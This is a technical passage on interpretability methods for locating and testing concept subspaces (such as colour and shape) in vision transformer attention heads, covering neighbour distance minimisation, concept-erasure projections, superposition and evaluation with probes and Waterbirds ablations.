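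Another problem is feature splitting, in which one feature may split into several narrower ones as the dictionary grows, for example "red" into "dark red", "red fruit" and "red fabric". Fel and colleagues list overly specific features among the known weaknesses of autoencoders. Their dictionary of 16,000 concepts for DINOv2 has a feature that responds to barbers but not to their clients. Combining all the red features would recover the general concept, but "red fruit" would also bring fruit into the span. The number of features is therefore a poor estimate of the number of dimensions a concept needs.

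### Neighbour distance minimisation

Huang and Hahn (2026), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, learn the subspaces directly, without first collecting directions. Their method, neighbour distance minimisation (NDM), assumes that concepts come in groups, that at most one concept from each group is present at a time, and that concepts from different groups occur independently. The groups correspond closely to attributes, and the concepts within them to values. For example, a patch may be red or green, and round or square, in any combination.

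A model can store mutually exclusive concepts along overlapping directions with little confusion, because they never occur together. Concepts that often occur together would interfere if their directions overlapped, so training should push them towards perpendicular directions. If this holds, each attribute has its own subspace, perpendicular to the others, and only the directions for values of the same attribute can overlap.

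To see how the method finds such subspaces, suppose the earlier head, which writes three colours along a triangle in the first two dimensions, now writes shape along the third. Each output contains one colour and one shape, both of varying strength. The outputs lie on three lines when projected onto the colour plane, but they spread over an area when projected onto a plane that mixes one colour axis with the shape axis. Points on a line have closer neighbours than points spread over an area. With 1,000 random points, the nearest neighbour is on average about 0.0005 away on a line of length 1 and about 0.016 away in a square of side 1. The division with the closest neighbours therefore separates colour from shape.

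NDM therefore learns an orthogonal matrix $R$, as DAS does, but without labels or a prediction of the model's answer. It divides the rotated coordinates into blocks and minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\,\min_{m\neq n}\,\lVert R_s h_n - R_s h_m\rVert ,$$

where $h_1,\dots,h_N$ are the recorded vectors and $R_s$ contains the rows of $R$ for block $s$. For every vector and every block, the formula measures the distance to the nearest other vector within that block. $R$ has to stay orthogonal, so training can't reduce the distances by shrinking the data.

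The columns of $R_s^\top$ are orthonormal, so $Q_s = R_s^\top$ is a basis for block $s$'s subspace, and $Q_sQ_s^\top$ projects onto that subspace. Together, the blocks' subspaces span the whole space without overlap.

The block sizes can't be learned the same way, because they can't be changed gradually. Huang and Hahn start with many small, equal blocks and regularly estimate the mutual information between them, which measures how much one block's coordinates reduce uncertainty about another's. If the mutual information between two blocks, adjusted for their size, exceeds a threshold, they merge the blocks and continue training. They stop when no pair exceeds the threshold.

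In a toy model that compressed 40 concepts from two groups into 12 dimensions, NDM recovered the two groups almost perfectly. The test on a real model used the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, where earlier work had established what some parts compute. It replaced one block at a time with its values from another text and measured the change in the model's answer. If one block holds a piece of information, such as the previous word, only replacing that block should have a large effect. The Gini coefficient measures how concentrated the effects are. It is 0 if all blocks have equal effects and approaches 1 if one block accounts for everything.

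| Division of GPT-2's residual stream | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Random rotation | 0.21 |
| Principal components, better of two orders | 0.38 |
| Groups of autoencoder features | 0.56 |
| NDM | 0.71 |

Huang and Hahn regard values above 0.6 as satisfactory. NDM's average is above 0.6, but some individual measurements are not. On two of the five tests, the autoencoder groups did better when the effects weren't adjusted for block size or variance. The NDM figures also come from the settings that scored best on these tests. Even so, blocks learned directly did better on average than the groups of autoencoder features, which are the closest existing test of the spans described at the start of this section.

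The blocks were often easy to interpret, though some small ones had no clear meaning. For one occurrence of the word "a", four blocks contained the word itself, the word before it, its position in the text and the topic. The researchers also gave the larger model Qwen2.5-1.5B texts that falsely state that Max Planck won a Nobel Prize in literature. One block of 256 dimensions mattered when the model recalled physics from its training, and another of 64 dimensions mattered when it copied the false answer from the text.

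These experiments all used the residual streams of language models, so they don't show how well NDM works in vision transformers. A head's output would be a convenient place to try it, because searching its 64 dimensions would take only modest computing power. Huang and Hahn start with blocks of at least 32 dimensions, but only two of these fit in a head, so the blocks would have to be smaller. Sixteen blocks of four dimensions would be a more sensible start for attributes such as colour.

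Images also fit the assumptions less well than text does. Each position in a text has one previous word, but a photograph may contain both a red car and a green one, so the class token can encode several colours. Attributes are also rarely independent. If most yellow objects in the dataset are bananas and lemons, the mutual information between colour and shape may be high enough for NDM to merge them. Lepori and colleagues' drawings would help here too, even without the labels.

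### Learning how to split the weights

Singular vectors of the weights are always perpendicular, which is a problem when concepts aren't. Parameter decomposition instead learns how to write the weights as a sum of pieces. In the earlier example of a head that writes "red" along (1, 0) and "tomato" along (0.8, 0.6), one possible sum is

$$5\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0 & 0.6\end{pmatrix} = 5\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\end{pmatrix} + 5\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 \\ 0.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

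The first piece writes only "red" and the second only "tomato". Infinitely many other sums give the same matrix, including the one from SVD, so the method needs a criterion for selecting this one. It looks for pieces such that each input needs only a few. An input that activates only the red reading direction needs just the first piece of this sum, but it would need both SVD pieces.

Huang and Hahn point to two methods of this kind from 2025. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, by Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, estimates how much each piece affects the output for a given input and favours pieces that are simple and rarely needed. Stochastic parameter decomposition, by Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, learns to predict which pieces an input needs and randomly weakens the others during training, so that the output has to stay about the same without them.

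Either method, applied to a value-output matrix, would give writing directions that can overlap. The span of the pieces needed for colour would be a candidate colour subspace. The split depends on the images, because red and tomato can end up in one piece if they always appear together.

### What to choose and how to name the result

None of these methods needs labels to find its directions, but each requires decisions that affect what it finds.

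| Method | Chosen in advance | What it finds | How to name it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Number of features; how many may be active | Single directions, which one must then group | Look at the images that activate a feature, or compare its effect with words in CLIP |
| NDM | Starting block size; distance measure; threshold for merging | Perpendicular subspaces that fill the space | Look at images with similar coordinates in a block and find what they share |
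| Parameter decomposition | Number of pieces; how strongly to limit their use | Pieces of the weights, whose writing directions one can group | Look at the images that need a piece |

Autoencoders need the most follow-up work, because someone has to decide which features belong to colour. In NDM, the merging threshold determines this grouping, so a poor threshold can put colour and shape in one subspace or split colour across two. NDM also assumes that attributes are perpendicular. Parameter decomposition and autoencoders don't, but all three methods represent concepts as directions or linear subspaces. The next section covers an account of DINOv2 that represents concepts as regions instead.

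Naming a block also takes more work than naming a feature. A feature for red is active or inactive, so the images that activate it most strongly suggest a label. In a block for colour, every image has some position, and the label comes from what changes across positions. To find it, one can pick several images far apart in the block, find the nearest neighbours of each, and check whether each group has a single colour but a mix of shapes. If the red group contains only apples and the green group only leaves, the block may represent objects instead of colour, and these images aren't enough to tell which.

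## When concepts share directions

A concept subspace is easiest to use when no other concept shares it. Two concepts can share directions because they occur together in photographs, as water and waterbirds do, or because they are related in meaning, like red and crimson or animal and dog. A head may also write more concepts than it has dimensions, and some concepts may not correspond to directions at all. The remedy depends on the cause: better-chosen images can break the correlation between water and waterbirds, but they can't add dimensions to a 64-dimensional head.

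### The price of separating two directions

Suppose a head writes redness along $u = (1, 0)$ and gloss along $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. Both directions have length 1, and the cosine between them is 0.6. An image with redness $a$ and gloss $b$ gives the output

$$x = a\,u + b\,v = (a + 0.6b,\; 0.8b).$$

Projecting onto $u$ gives $a + 0.6b$, so the measurement of redness includes 60% of the gloss. Deleting $u$ instead leaves $(0, 0.8b)$, so it removes all the redness but also 36% of the squared length of the gloss vector.

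The reader $w = (1, -0.75)$ does better. Its inner product with $v$ is zero and its inner product with $u$ is 1, so $w\cdot x = a$ exactly. The price is its length of 1.25. If the output also contains noise of equal strength in every direction, $w$ picks up 1.25 times as much of it as a reader of length 1 would. For two directions at an angle $\theta$, the factor is $1/\sin\theta$. A reader built from a slightly wrong estimate of $v$ also leaks, and the same factor multiplies that leak:

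| Cosine between the directions | Noise factor | Gloss leaking in if $v$ is off by 2 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 3.5% |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 4.4% |
| 0.8 | 1.67 | 5.8% |
| 0.95 | 3.2 | 11% |
| 0.99 | 7.1 | 25% |

To edit the output rather than measure it, one can use an oblique projection, which removes one concept along its own direction instead of at a right angle to what it keeps:

$$E = u\,w^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.75 \\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad I - E = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.75 \\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

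$E$ keeps $u$ and maps $v$ to zero, while $I-E$ maps $u$ to zero and keeps $v$. The two parts still sum to the original output, but they are no longer perpendicular, so their squared lengths don't sum to the output's squared length and we can't express the colour part as a share of the total.

Another way to describe the same operation is to change the inner product, which defines what counts as perpendicular. With $\langle x, y\rangle_G = x^\top G\,y$ and

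$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.75 \\ -0.75 & 2.125\end{pmatrix},$$

Under this inner product, $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular and still have length 1. The perpendicular projection is then $E$, so the noise problem remains. In practice, whitening sets $G$ to the inverse of the outputs' covariance matrix. This gives the matrix above if redness and gloss vary independently and equally strongly, but if they vary together, it gives a different matrix, under which $u$ and $v$ aren't perpendicular. LEACE, the erasure method from earlier, is an oblique projection that uses the inner product from whitening.

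The approach extends to several concepts by putting their directions in the columns of a matrix $A$ and using the rows of its pseudo-inverse as readers. This requires the directions to be linearly independent, so it handles at most 64 concepts per head. Suppose the head also writes stripes along $t = (0, 1)$. Since $v = 0.6u + 0.8t$, any linear reader that gives zero for redness and for stripes also gives zero for gloss. No linear map can separate three concepts whose directions lie in one plane, whatever the inner product.

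### Concepts that occur together

Suppose the first coordinate of a head's output is the background $b$ (+1 for water, −1 for land) and the second is the type of bird $s$ (+1 for waterbirds, −1 for landbirds). The two directions are perpendicular, so the head doesn't mix the concepts. But if both kinds of bird are equally common and the background matches the bird in 95% of the photographs, the correlation between $b$ and $s$ is 0.9. The difference between the average outputs for water and land then tilts towards the bird-type direction, just as the colour direction tilted towards shape in the earlier example, where most red objects were round.

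Balanced images are again the best remedy. Without them, erasing the background also damages the representation of the bird. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) calls existing removal methods "overzealous" because they also remove part of the desirable features.

LEACE would change the output to $(0,\; s - 0.9b)$ here. The result is uncorrelated with the background, but the second coordinate is now 0.1 for a waterbird on water and 1.9 for a waterbird on land. The covariance between that coordinate and bird type has fallen from 1 to 0.19.

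SPLINCE, which Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) introduced in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, protects a task that the user chooses. For an unwanted concept $z$ and a task label $y$, it looks for a linear map $P$ with

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Px, z) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Cov}(Px, y) = \mathrm{Cov}(x, y).$$

SPLINCE is the map that changes the representation least among those that satisfy both conditions. Holstege and colleagues prove that this solution is unique. Like LEACE, it is an oblique projection, but the two differ in what they keep.

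In the bird example, only one map meets both conditions:

$$Px = (s - 0.9b)\begin{pmatrix} 4.74 \\ 5.26\end{pmatrix}.$$

The edit restores the covariance with the type of bird, but it has a considerable drawback. A waterbird on water now gives (0.47, 0.53), while a waterbird on land gives (9, 10). The large values for the rare combinations offset the small values for the common ones, and the edit amplifies any small noise in the original output about seven times in the second coordinate. If background and bird were less correlated, the edit would change the output much less.

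Whether SPLINCE is worth this drawback depends on the classifier applied afterwards. LEACE and SPLINCE discard the same part of the output, so a linear classifier retrained without regularisation can reach the same predictions from either. The predictions differ if the classifier stays fixed, as CLIP's text vectors do. SPLINCE removed protected attributes with less damage to the main task than other methods on Bias in Bios (predicting occupations from biographies) and Winobias (a test of gender bias in language). Its only image test used the raw pixels of CelebA portraits, so there is little evidence of how well it works in vision transformers. The user must also choose which task to protect, and preserving the covariance with shape doesn't preserve texture.

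Neighbour distance minimisation relies on training to make the directions of concepts that often occur together perpendicular. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined whether co-occurrence shapes directions in DINOv2-B, using a sparse autoencoder that describes image tokens with 32,000 concepts. They found only a weak positive correlation between how often two concepts were active together and how similar their directions were. They point out that a method that reconstructs its inputs may produce a positive correlation automatically.

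### Concepts related in meaning

Because every dog is an animal, anyone who can read "dog" from a subspace can also infer "animal". The second requirement for a concept subspace is that other concepts be unreadable inside it, but this can't apply to concepts that the target implies. A reasonable version would require that the dog subspace not reveal the dog's colour or surroundings.

*Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) describes a geometry that separates the levels of a hierarchy. The vectors of child concepts cluster around their parent's vector, and the difference between each child and the parent is perpendicular to the parent. The paper reports empirical support for these conditions in vision-language models. *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2026) gives an explicit construction with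 this property. A parent $\mu$ with $b$ children has a set of $b-1$ perpendicular offset directions $U$, and child $j$ lies at $\mu + U d_j$. The vectors $d_j$ are the corners of a regular simplex, the generalisation of an equilateral triangle, centred on the origin.

For example, if red is at (2, 0, 0) and scarlet, crimson and cherry red add offsets of (0, 1, 0), (0, −0.5, 0.87) and (0, −0.5, −0.87), each shade has a cosine of 0.89 with red. The average of the three shades gives the direction for red, and the differences between them span a plane for the shade. Deleting red leaves that plane unchanged, so there is no need to separate crimson from red with an oblique reader, which would carry a large penalty according to the table above.

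The construction requires offsets to be perpendicular to the parent and its ancestors, but not to the offsets of other families. Shades of red and shades of blue could therefore use the same dimensions, perhaps because both vary from light to dark. This saves space, but a position in these shared dimensions identifies crimson only if we also know the colour is red. So for related concepts, it makes more sense to search for a general subspace and then for differences within it than to search for a separate subspace for each concept.

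### More concepts than dimensions

In superposition, a layer with $n$ dimensions linearly represents many more than $n$ concepts. Only $n$ directions can be mutually perpendicular, so the rest must overlap. For $N$ directions of length 1 in $n$ dimensions, a result known as the Welch bound says that at least one pair must satisfy

$$|\cos\theta| \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n\,(N-1)}}.$$

With 1,000 concepts in a 64-dimensional head, the bound is 0.12, so the overlaps can be small, but there are many of them. Random directions in 64 dimensions typically have cosines of about ±0.125. If four other concepts are active at full strength, their combined interference with a reader for a fifth is typically about 0.25. With 64 other active concepts, it is typically about 1, as large as the signal.

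Superposition therefore works best when concepts are sparse, meaning that only a few are active in any one image. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, describes how Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in toy models in 2022. As concepts became sparser, these small networks switched to storing more concepts than they had dimensions. The concepts' directions formed regular shapes such as triangles, pentagons and tetrahedrons.

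Sparsity also lets us recover concepts that no linear map can separate. In the plane with redness along (1, 0), gloss along (0.6, 0.8) and stripes along (0, 1), the output (0.6, 0.8) could mean that the object has gloss 1, or that it has redness 0.6 and stripes 0.8. If concepts are rarely active together, the explanation with fewer concepts is the better guess. Compressed sensing uses the same principle to reconstruct signals from fewer measurements than unknowns, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) describes superposition as this idea applied to neural networks.

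Choosing the explanation with the fewest concepts isn't a linear operation, because the gloss found in the sum of two outputs needn't equal the sum of the gloss found in each. The encoder of a sparse autoencoder can learn to approximate this choice, but a projector can't. The choice can also be wrong, since a faintly red, striped object would be classified as glossy.

What the model itself can recover also matters. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) defines superposition relative to a class of decoders, so a nonlinear decoder may recover a concept that a linear one can't. CLIP's final comparison with a sentence is linear in each contribution if we hold the normalisation fixed, so it can't undo the interference in a head's direct contribution, even if an autoencoder can. Later MLP blocks are nonlinear and can use what the head writes to other tokens.

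There is little direct evidence about what happens inside a head that has more features than dimensions. In a toy experiment in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026), a head with five dimensions had to handle five to ten pairs of features. The surplus features mostly shared the weakest singular vector, and most of the other singular vectors still matched a single feature. If heads in trained vision models behave the same way, the strong channels that SITH labels may each carry mostly one concept, and most of the mixing may be in the weak channels. The paper describes the study as preliminary, and it concerns the matrix that compares tokens, not the value-output matrix.

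Superposition can also extend across heads. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaced attention layers in language models with many small learned units and found that about 25% of them were spread over several of the original heads. Searching all the heads of a layer together might recover such units whole, but it would mean working in 1,024 dimensions instead of 64.

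### Why different attributes might be nearly perpendicular

For broad attributes such as colour and shape, the search may be easier than these forms of overlap suggest. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) argue in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* that a model must keep such attributes perpendicular for linear classifiers to work reliably on new combinations.

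Their argument concerns a fixed image encoder with one linear classifier per attribute, trained on a subset of the possible combinations. They require that the classifiers be correct for every combination, seen or unseen, and that training on a different valid subset give the same probabilities. For attributes with two values each, they prove that the representation of an image must then be a sum of one vector per attribute,

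$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_{i,c_i},$$

where $c_i$ is the value of attribute $i$. The difference $u_{i,1} - u_{i,0}$ for one attribute must also be perpendicular to the difference for every other attribute.

The proof uses the fact that gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the classifier with the widest margin between the two classes. A small example shows how overlap makes that classifier unreliable. Let a green square be at (0, 0). Turning it red adds (1, 0) and turning it into a circle adds (0.6, 0.8), so a red square is at (1, 0), a green circle at (0.6, 0.8) and a red circle at (1.6, 0.8). Now train a classifier for colour on three of the four combinations:

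- If the red circle is missing, the widest margin is along (1, −0.75), the oblique reader from before. The classifier gets the red circle right.
- If the green circle is missing, the widest margin is along (1, 0), with the boundary halfway between the two squares, at 0.5. The green circle has a first coordinate of 0.6, so the classifier calls it red.

If changing a square into a circle added (0, 1) instead, the classifier would be correct and the same in both cases. The directions for values of a single attribute, such as red and blue, can still overlap. Neighbour distance minimisation makes the same assumption, but bases it on interference rather than generalisation.

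Uselis and colleagues also prove that $k$ attributes need at least $k$ dimensions, however many values each has. This is far below the earlier count of one dimension fewer than the number of values, because a single line can hold many values in order, such as from small to large. If each classifier could give only two scores, one for the right value and one for all others, the minimum would rise to $1 + k(n-1)$ for attributes with $n$ values. Eight attributes with six values each would therefore need at least 8 dimensions, or 41 with two-score classifiers, and either number would fit in a head.

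To see how close real models come, the researchers tested CLIP, SigLIP (a similar model with a different training loss) and DINO models on collections of images that combine attributes systematically. One collection, dSprites, varies the shape, size, colour, orientation and position of simple figures. The researchers estimated $u_{i,j}$ by averaging the representations of all images with value $j$ of attribute $i$. Because the images cover all combinations, the waterbird problem doesn't affect these averages.

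| Measurement | Trained models | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the sum of one vector per attribute | 0.4–0.6 | 0.12–0.42 (random) |
| Average similarity of directions between attributes | 0.09–0.12 | 0.32 (untrained encoder) |
| Average similarity of directions within an attribute | 0.53–0.55 | |

Overlap between two such attributes would hardly matter, since a cosine of about 0.1 raises noise by only half a percent. Attributes with ordered values needed at most four principal components, and often two, while those with discrete values needed more. Models whose representations were closer to a sum of this kind were better at recognising attributes in combinations their classifiers hadn't seen.

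However, even after the researchers restricted the representations to the part their classifiers use, the sum left about half the variance unexplained. The rest could include vectors specific to combinations, such as red squares, which no colour subspace would properly capture. Because the reported overlaps are averages, a few pairs of attributes could also overlap much more. The theory describes an ideal, and Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that real models may satisfy its stability condition only approximately and that an encoder is usually trained once, on a single dataset.

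These results also concern whole representations, and attributes that are perpendicular there need not be perpendicular in each head. One head could write colour and shape along directions with a cosine of 0.6 and another along directions with a cosine of −0.6, and the overlaps would cancel in the sum. The measurement would be easy to repeat on single heads because it requires only averages over a balanced set of images.

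### Curves and regions instead of directions

A concept can also be nonlinear, meaning its values don't lie along a line. The colour wheel from earlier is a mild example, since it still fits in a plane. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) looked at how representations change during natural videos. In a ViT-B/16 trained with labels and in one trained with DINO, the representations of the frames followed a more curved path than the raw pixels did. Many properties change at once in a video, so we can't tell from this which concepts are curved, but it is a reason not to assume that a gradual change in the world moves an output in a constant direction.

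Fel, Wang and colleagues offer an account in which concepts are regions. They call it the Minkowski representation hypothesis, after a way of adding sets. The Minkowski sum $A \oplus B$ consists of every point that one gets by adding a point of $A$ to a point of $B$. According to the hypothesis, a layer's representations form such a sum,

$$X = P_1 \oplus P_2 \oplus \dots \oplus P_m,$$

where each $P_i$ is a convex region whose corners are landmarks. A point in a region is a weighted average of its landmarks, with positive weights that sum to 1. In their example, a token from a picture of a rabbit could combine a mixture of animal landmarks with a mixture of position landmarks and a mixture of depth landmarks. Only a few of the regions contribute to any one token. An image has a concept to the degree that it lies near the concept's landmark, so the concept has a maximum, whereas one can move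 along a direction forever.

The idea fits how attention works. A head's contribution is a weighted average of the vectors $W_{VO} z_i$, so it lies in their convex hull. The block adds the outputs of its heads, so the total lies in the Minkowski sum of the heads' convex hulls. If each head could produce any set of attention weights, the block's outputs would fill this sum.

This part of the argument is a proof, but it establishes less than the hypothesis claims. The corners $W_{VO} z_i$ come from the tokens of the current image, so they differ between images. The hypothesis requires landmarks that stay the same across images, such as one for "rabbit" and one for "brown", and the proof doesn't guarantee them. The proof also gives one region per head, which doesn't explain how colour and shape would divide a head that carries both.

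Fel and colleagues tested the hypothesis on tokens from the last layer of DINOv2-B, with three results:

- **Paths between tokens.** Points on the straight line between two tokens quickly moved away from all real tokens. Paths that went from neighbour to neighbour stayed close to them.
- **Reconstruction from landmarks.** They approximated the tokens of each image as weighted averages of a few landmarks, which were themselves averages of tokens. With about ten landmarks per image, the error was as low as that of a sparse autoencoder, or lower.
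- **Groups of landmarks.** After clustering, landmarks that were active together formed distinct blocks, as one would expect if they belonged to separate regions.

The evidence from paths is harder to interpret than it looks. A path from neighbour to neighbour passes through real tokens by construction, so it can't stray far from the data. A sum of convex regions is also convex, so a straight line between two of its points stays inside it. Straight lines could leave the data only if the tokens filled just part of the sum, perhaps because each token uses only a few regions. The reconstruction result favours the landmarks because they are fitted to each image separately, while the autoencoder has one dictionary for all images and uses only eight concepts per token. Clustering tends to produce visible blocks.

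Fel and colleagues describe their results as "compatible evidence, not proof", present the hypothesis as a working one, and say they don't claim to contradict the linear view. Their other measurements raise doubts only about the simplest version of that view, in which concepts are sparse and nearly perpendicular. Most directions in their dictionary were almost perpendicular, but more pairs overlapped strongly than in a random dictionary or in one that spreads its directions as evenly as possible. Some pairs pointed in opposite directions and seemed to be two ends of one concept. Some of this overlap may come from the archetypal method they used to train the autoencoder, since its averages of data points can look alike for the reason given earlier.

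For concept subspaces, the most useful part of this work is a mathematical result that holds whether or not the landmarks exist. Given only the total set $X$, one generally can't work out which regions produced it. For example, a rectangle of width 4 and height 2 could be the sum of a horizontal segment of length 4 and a vertical one of length 2, or of two horizontal segments, of lengths 1 and 3, and the same vertical one. One therefore can't tell from the rectangle whether two heads produced it or three. Recording each head's output removes the ambiguity, and Fel and colleagues suggest using such intermediate signals. This is another reason to look inside components before adding them up.

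### Linear edits under the two accounts

The linear and regional accounts lead to different edits. Suppose the horizontal position in the rectangle represents colour, from green at 0 to red at 4, and an image lies at (3, 1). A linear edit that adds 10 along the red direction gives (13, 1), which no image produces. An edit based on landmarks moves the point to (4, 1) and stops there. Fel and colleagues suggest that this kind of overshoot could explain why steering with autoencoder features stops helping, or even backfires, at high strengths.

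Other explanations are possible, though. CLIP divides each representation by its length before comparing it with text, so adding more and more of a direction $d$ to a representation $z$ gives

$$\cos(z + \lambda d,\; t) \;\to\; \cos(d, t) \quad\text{as } \lambda \to \infty.$$

The effect levels off even if redness is perfectly linear. A plateau alone therefore isn't evidence for landmarks.

The successful edits described in earlier sections are weaker evidence for the linear account than they first appear. Lepori and colleagues swapped colour and shape separately, the weights in ResiDual improved classification, and Nalagatla and colleagues changed a classifier's decision every time by adding a fixed pattern. But a swap replaces one real value with another, so it tends to stay within the regions that real images occupy and would work under either account. Lepori and colleagues' experiment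 with artificial colours even slightly favours regions, because the comparison failed for random vectors. Edits to whole heads don't help decide between the accounts. *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026), for instance, identifies heads that influence whether a model completes an ambiguous outline as convex or concave, and uses them to steer that choice, but it doesn't divide the heads into directions.

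The two accounts can also both be right at different levels. If a head had six fixed colour landmarks, the differences between them would span at most five dimensions, the same subspace one would get from averages over labelled images. A projector onto this subspace would still extract colour and could still erase it. Within the subspace, however, one would identify red by its distance from the red landmark instead of its position along a red axis, and change an object's colour by moving its coordinates towards another landmark without leaving the range found in real images.

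## Testing whether a subspace isolates a concept

A search for a colour subspace nearly always returns one, because the average outputs for red and green objects differ slightly even in a head that has nothing to do with colour. A separate test, on images the search didn't use, must therefore check whether the subspace isolates colour. Testing the five requirements listed earlier involves measuring what a classifier can read from each part of the output and how the model's answers change when one part is altered.

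### Reading the two parts

For one head and two attributes, the reading test needs four probes. Two are trained to predict colour and shape from the coordinates inside the subspace, $Q^\top c$, and the other two to predict them from the remainder. If the subspace isolates colour, colour can be predicted only from the coordinates inside it, and shape only from the remainder. Texture, size and position each need their own pair of probes, because a subspace that contains no information about shape may still contain information about texture.

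Raw accuracies are hard to compare, since guessing among three shapes is easier than guessing among eight. A simple correction is

$$r = \frac{a - a_0}{a_{\text{head}} - a_0},$$

where $a$ is the probe's accuracy, $a_0$ the accuracy of guessing and $a_{\text{head}}$ the accuracy of a probe that sees the head's whole output. Suppose a head reveals which of eight shapes is present 80% of the time, and the colour subspace reveals it 26% of the time. Guessing gives 12.5%, so $r$ is 0.2, which is a moderate leak.

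Random subspaces of the same dimension provide the most important comparison. Let the columns of $B$ be an orthonormal basis for a random four-dimensional subspace of a head's 64 coordinates. Averaged over all possible orientations,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[BB^\top\right] = \frac{4}{64}\,I ,$$

so such a subspace holds 6.25% of the head's variance on average. If the variance is evenly spread, every one holds exactly 6.25%. If a few directions dominate, some random subspaces hold much more than others, so one needs many draws.

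Projecting a head's outputs onto a smaller subspace reduces a linear probe's accuracy more slowly than it reduces variance. Suppose the head's average outputs for red and green objects lie eight standard deviations apart, with equal noise in every direction. A random four-dimensional subspace that keeps 1/16 of the squared distance between these averages keeps 1/4 of the distance, so they are still about two standard deviations apart and a linear probe is right 84% of the time. An accuracy of 84% inside a proposed colour subspace is therefore no evidence that it captures colour better than a random subspace. Similarly, if a probe can read shape from the proposed subspace as well as from a random one, the proposed subspace hasn't excluded shape.

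A subspace found by a search usually holds more variance than a random one, and this alone makes it more informative and more damaging to remove. Adding a comparison with a subspace of equal variance helps, for instance one built by picking principal components at random until they hold the same share of the variance.

Probe results can also be misleading. A colour probe trained only on apples and limes may learn to distinguish the fruits instead, so it should be tested on shapes that weren't in its training data. A linear probe may miss a value that lies between two others, as red did in the triangle example, so a small nonlinear classifier is also worth trying.

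### Changing one part

Swapping the inside part between two images that differ in both colour and shape tests its effect on the model. If a red square receives the colour part of a blue circle, CLIP's output should move towards "a blue square". The colour margin, meaning how much better the image matches "blue" than "red", shows whether the colour changed, and a similar margin for "circle" against "square" shows whether the shape stayed the same.

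For a head's direct contribution, with the normalisation held fixed, each margin is a linear function of the head's 64 coordinates. If $g$ is the vector of its 64 sensitivities, and $y_b$ and $y_s$ are the outputs for the base and source images, the swap changes the margin by

$$g^\top BB^\top (y_s - y_b).$$

The effects of swapping the part inside the subspace and swapping the rest therefore add up to the effect of swapping the whole output, and we can express each as a share of that total.

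| Part swapped | Share of the colour effect | Share of the shape effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole output | 100% | 100% |
| Ideal colour subspace | 100% | 0% |
| Everything outside the ideal colour subspace | 0% | 100% |
| Random four-dimensional subspace, on average | 6.25% | 6.25% |

The shares can be negative or exceed 100% because two parts of one output may shift the colour margin in opposite directions. They are also meaningless when the total is close to zero. If swapping the head's whole output hardly changes the margin, the head directly contributes little usable colour information, and a subspace inside it that changes the margin a lot is suspect.

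Mean ablation needs the same comparisons. If the subspace isolates colour, replacing the head's component in that subspace with its average should weaken colour judgements about as much as averaging the whole head's output, but weaken shape and texture judgements less.

### Images whose attributes vary independently

All these tests work best when every colour occurs equally often with every shape. Several public datasets have this property or make it easy to achieve:

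- 3D Shapes contains 480,000 rendered pictures of one object in a room. They cover every combination of 10 object colours, 10 wall colours, 10 floor colours, 4 shapes, 8 sizes and 15 viewing angles.
- MPI3D shows objects held by a robot arm in 6 colours, 6 shapes and 2 sizes, against varying backgrounds. One version consists of real photographs.
- CLEVR comes with software for rendering new scenes with 8 colours, 3 shapes, 2 sizes and 2 materials, metal and rubber. It suits tests that need texture as well as colour.
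- dSprites, the collection of simple figures from the previous section, is white on black in its standard version, so a colour test needs a coloured version.

Lepori and colleagues' drawings would also work. But all such images look unlike the photographs the models were trained on, and Basile and colleagues found that the principal components of late heads often change between photographs and drawings. A subspace that passes the test on rendered objects therefore still needs a check on photographs, for example with the same car digitally repainted.

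### The Waterbirds test

Most published edits of vision transformers are tested less directly. The Waterbirds dataset contains images of waterbirds and landbirds cut from photographs and pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. The model has to identify the kind of bird, but many models rely on the background instead. The images fall into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background, and models usually do worst on one of the two groups in which bird and background conflict.

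Gandelsman and colleagues read the TextSpan labels of CLIP's heads, manually marked every head that seemed to deal with places, and mean-ablated the direct contributions of the marked heads. As a control, they ablated ten random heads, repeated this five times, and reported the best result.

| Model | Unedited | Place heads ablated | Random heads, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6 | 57.5 | 52.3 |
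| ViT-L/14 | 47.7 | 72.9 | 57.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2 | 43.3 | 37.0 |

The best-known result of this kind is the rise in worst-group score from about 48% to 73% in ViT-L/14. Removing randomly chosen heads also raised the score, by ten points in the best of five attempts, although reporting only the best attempt favours the control. In ViT-B/16, the best random choice achieved more than half of the improvement. A higher worst-group score is therefore weak evidence that the removed heads dealt with places, unless it clearly exceeds what random removals achieve.

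Balasubramanian and colleagues extended the test to six models. In each model, they mean-ablated the ten components that scored highest for location relative to their score for the class "bird". They also rebuilt the dataset because some of the original background photographs contained birds.

| Model | Worst group, before → after | Average of the four groups, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.7 → 74.4 | 72.7 → 79.0 |
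| DeiT | 73.3 → 81.5 | 87.4 → 91.3 |
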